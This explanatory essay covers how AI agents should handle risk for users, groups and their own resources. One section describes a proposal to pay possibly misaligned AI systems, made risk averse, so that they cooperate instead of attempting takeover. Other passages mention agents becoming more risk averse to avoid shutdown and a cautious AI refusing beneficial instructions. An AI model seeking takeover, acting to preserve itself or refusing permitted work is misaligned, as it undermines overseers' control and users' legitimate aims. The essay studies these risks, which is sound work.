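An AI agent that faithfully follows a cautious user's risk attitude can endanger other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very risk averse about being late. Her self-driving car calculates that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time. This fits her aversion to lateness, which doesn't reflect the risk to people on the pavement.

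A natural solution is to let a passenger's risk attitude govern only the outcomes that affect her. A self-driving car could leave an hour early for a cautious passenger and still refuse to speed for anyone. This works for harms that the developer can identify in advance.

A rule for individual agents works less well when the harm comes from many agents together. If large numbers of bold agents enter a market, they may drive up prices and force cautious people to take risks to keep up. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to Chicago traffic that moves 20 mph over the limit, where a careful driver has to speed because driving much slower is dangerous. Each agent might be within reasonable limits, so such a rule would not solve the problem.

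### Reckless users

An AI agent that acts purely as its user's proxy would put all his savings into lottery tickets if he wanted it to. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the developer could share the blame. A person who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, and one who never has them checked is negligent. By the same standard, a developer who releases an agent knowing that it takes unreasonable risks is reckless, and one who never tests how it handles risk is negligent.

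The user might answer that it is his money. That is a good reason not to stop him, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help. A human adviser can't prevent a client from putting everything into cryptocurrency, but he can decline to make the trades. Similarly, a developer can let an agent follow its user's risk attitude within limits and leave the user to take larger gambles himself.

Someone still has to set the limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer no general rule, and they note that the line is unclear even for speeding, where driving 30 mph over the speed limit is reckless but 15 is debatable. A fixed menu has the same problem, since the experts behind Schwab's table chose to leave out an all-stock portfolio. Developers' own risk attitudes will also affect the limits they set. A developer who fears lawsuits more than dissatisfied customers will probably set tight limits.

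### Caution over an agent's own resources

An agent may also control resources of its own, such as money or computing time. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that, for safety, developers should try to make AI systems risk averse about these resources. A future system might be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and might try to seize control to achieve them. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying such systems to cooperate and letting them spend the money on their own goals, within safe limits.

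This would be unaffordable if the system were risk neutral. With a 50% chance of taking over all the resources in the universe, it would want more than half of them as payment. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend CARA, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. (Adding 1 to the earlier formula doesn't change any choice.) This utility never exceeds 1, however large w becomes, so a 50% chance of taking over is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour a promise to pay it x dollars. Cooperating is then worth 0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x is about $394. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day. If the system were 90% sure of being paid, about $81 would be enough.

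No payment would be enough if the system thought a takeover was more likely to succeed than the promise was to be kept. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal may not work for extremely powerful systems, and hope to use deals with earlier systems to prepare for those. Too much caution would also cause trouble, because with α = 0.1 the system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

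A more serious objection is that nobody can safely train or test a system on a real opportunity to take over the world. Developers would have to train it on small gambles and hope its caution carries over. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. They add that the system needs only a general preference for likely, modest payments over unlikely, enormous ones. In *Risk averse AIs*, a discussion of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter still finds such carry-over somewhat implausible in a badly misaligned system. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the question in advance.

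In *Risk averse AIs*, on the forum LessWrong, another commenter doubts that the deals would achieve much. The commenter argues that people would take a failed takeover more seriously than a system's admission in a laboratory that it was misaligned, and that developers might get little work from a model that had made such an admission because they might refuse to use it. These are reasons to expect less from the deals, but a system that prefers a small payment to a takeover attempt would still be safer than one that does not.

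Thornley and MacAskill themselves point out that a risk-averse system that cares about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because following it would slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. They advise developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

### Can a cautious agent serve a bold user?

An agent can be more cautious with its own money than with a user's. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of hedge fund traders, who are mostly risk averse about their own wealth but have bonuses that encourage them to be closer to risk neutral with the fund's money.

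Suppose an agent has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with coefficient α, its utility depends only on its pay, and it receives a share c of whatever the client gets. It will then choose for her as someone with a coefficient of cα would choose for herself. For example, an agent with α = 0.01 might choose between a sure $40 for the client and a coin flip that gives her $100 or nothing. If it earns a dollar for each of her dollars, it takes the sure $40. With a 5% commission, the sure option pays the agent $2 and the flip is worth about $2.47 to it, so it takes the flip. With a 20% commission, it would choose as a client with α = 0.002 would. The developer could use the same cautious agent for clients with very different risk attitudes by paying it different commissions.

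The two aims conflict only if the agent's caution spreads from its own resources to choices it makes for the user. An agent trained to be cautious about everyone's money might take the sure $40 for a bold client, whatever the commission. Trained caution carried over only weakly to a user's money in the experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, but a developer would need to check this for each model.

An agent's circumstances can have a similar effect without any training. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* finds that when agents have to stop once their resources run out, the need to survive can make them more risk averse or more risk seeking than the person they work for would want. If one more failure would shut an agent down, it might avoid a gamble that its user would gladly take, since she could start another agent. Developers should therefore test the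 choices an agent makes for users both when its budget is full and when it is nearly empty.

### One gamble and three people

Following the user's risk attitude is harder when there are several users. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl share an agent that can accept or refuse an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $50. Their CARA coefficients are 0.001, 0.005 and 0.03. The gamble is worth $22 to Ann and $11 to Ben, but Carl would pay $27 to avoid it.

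| Rule | Value of the gamble | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three certainty equivalents | $2 | Accept |
| Average the three coefficients | −$5 | Refuse |
| Follow the most cautious person | −$27 | Refuse |
| Follow whoever bears the loss, if that is Ann | $22 | Accept |
| Follow whoever bears the loss, if that is Carl | −$27 | Refuse |

The two ways of averaging lead to opposite decisions, so a developer can't just tell the agent to average. If only Carl's money is at stake, averaging certainty equivalents would also commit him to a gamble he would pay to avoid. In that case, following the risk attitude of the person who bears the loss seems clearly better.

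That rule gives no answer when all three stand to lose $50. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that someone choosing for a group should follow its most cautious member, as long as that person's attitude is reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a carpool driver who discovers that the back seat belts are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to drive without fixing them, but not to arrive late because she fixed them.

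Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that losing the chance of a gain is also a harm. Refusing the gamble spares Carl something he would pay $27 to avoid, but it deprives Ann and Ben of something worth $33 to them in total. Buchak's rule also depends on what counts as reasonable. Carl would refuse an even chance of losing $50 no matter how much he could win, and some people would consider that too cautious to decide for everyone.

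When the risk is financial, the agent may not have to choose between their attitudes, because it can divide the risk differently. One share of the gamble is worth about $22 to Ann, and two are worth about $39. She could take over Carl's share and pay him $10, and both would be better off than if all three gambled or nobody did. Passengers in a car with broken seat belts can't trade their risks, so the agent would still need a rule for choosing between their attitudes.

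The agent also has to consider whether people will be honest about their risk attitudes. If it averages certainty equivalents, Carl can block the gamble by claiming that he would pay $40 to avoid it, much as a selfish player in the foraging game could choose location 3 to end up at 5. Learning from his past choices would make this harder, but he could still refuse a few small gambles beforehand to appear more cautious than he is. If the agent instead followed the risk attitude of whoever bore the loss, he would have no reason to mislead it, because he would only be influencing what it did with his own money.
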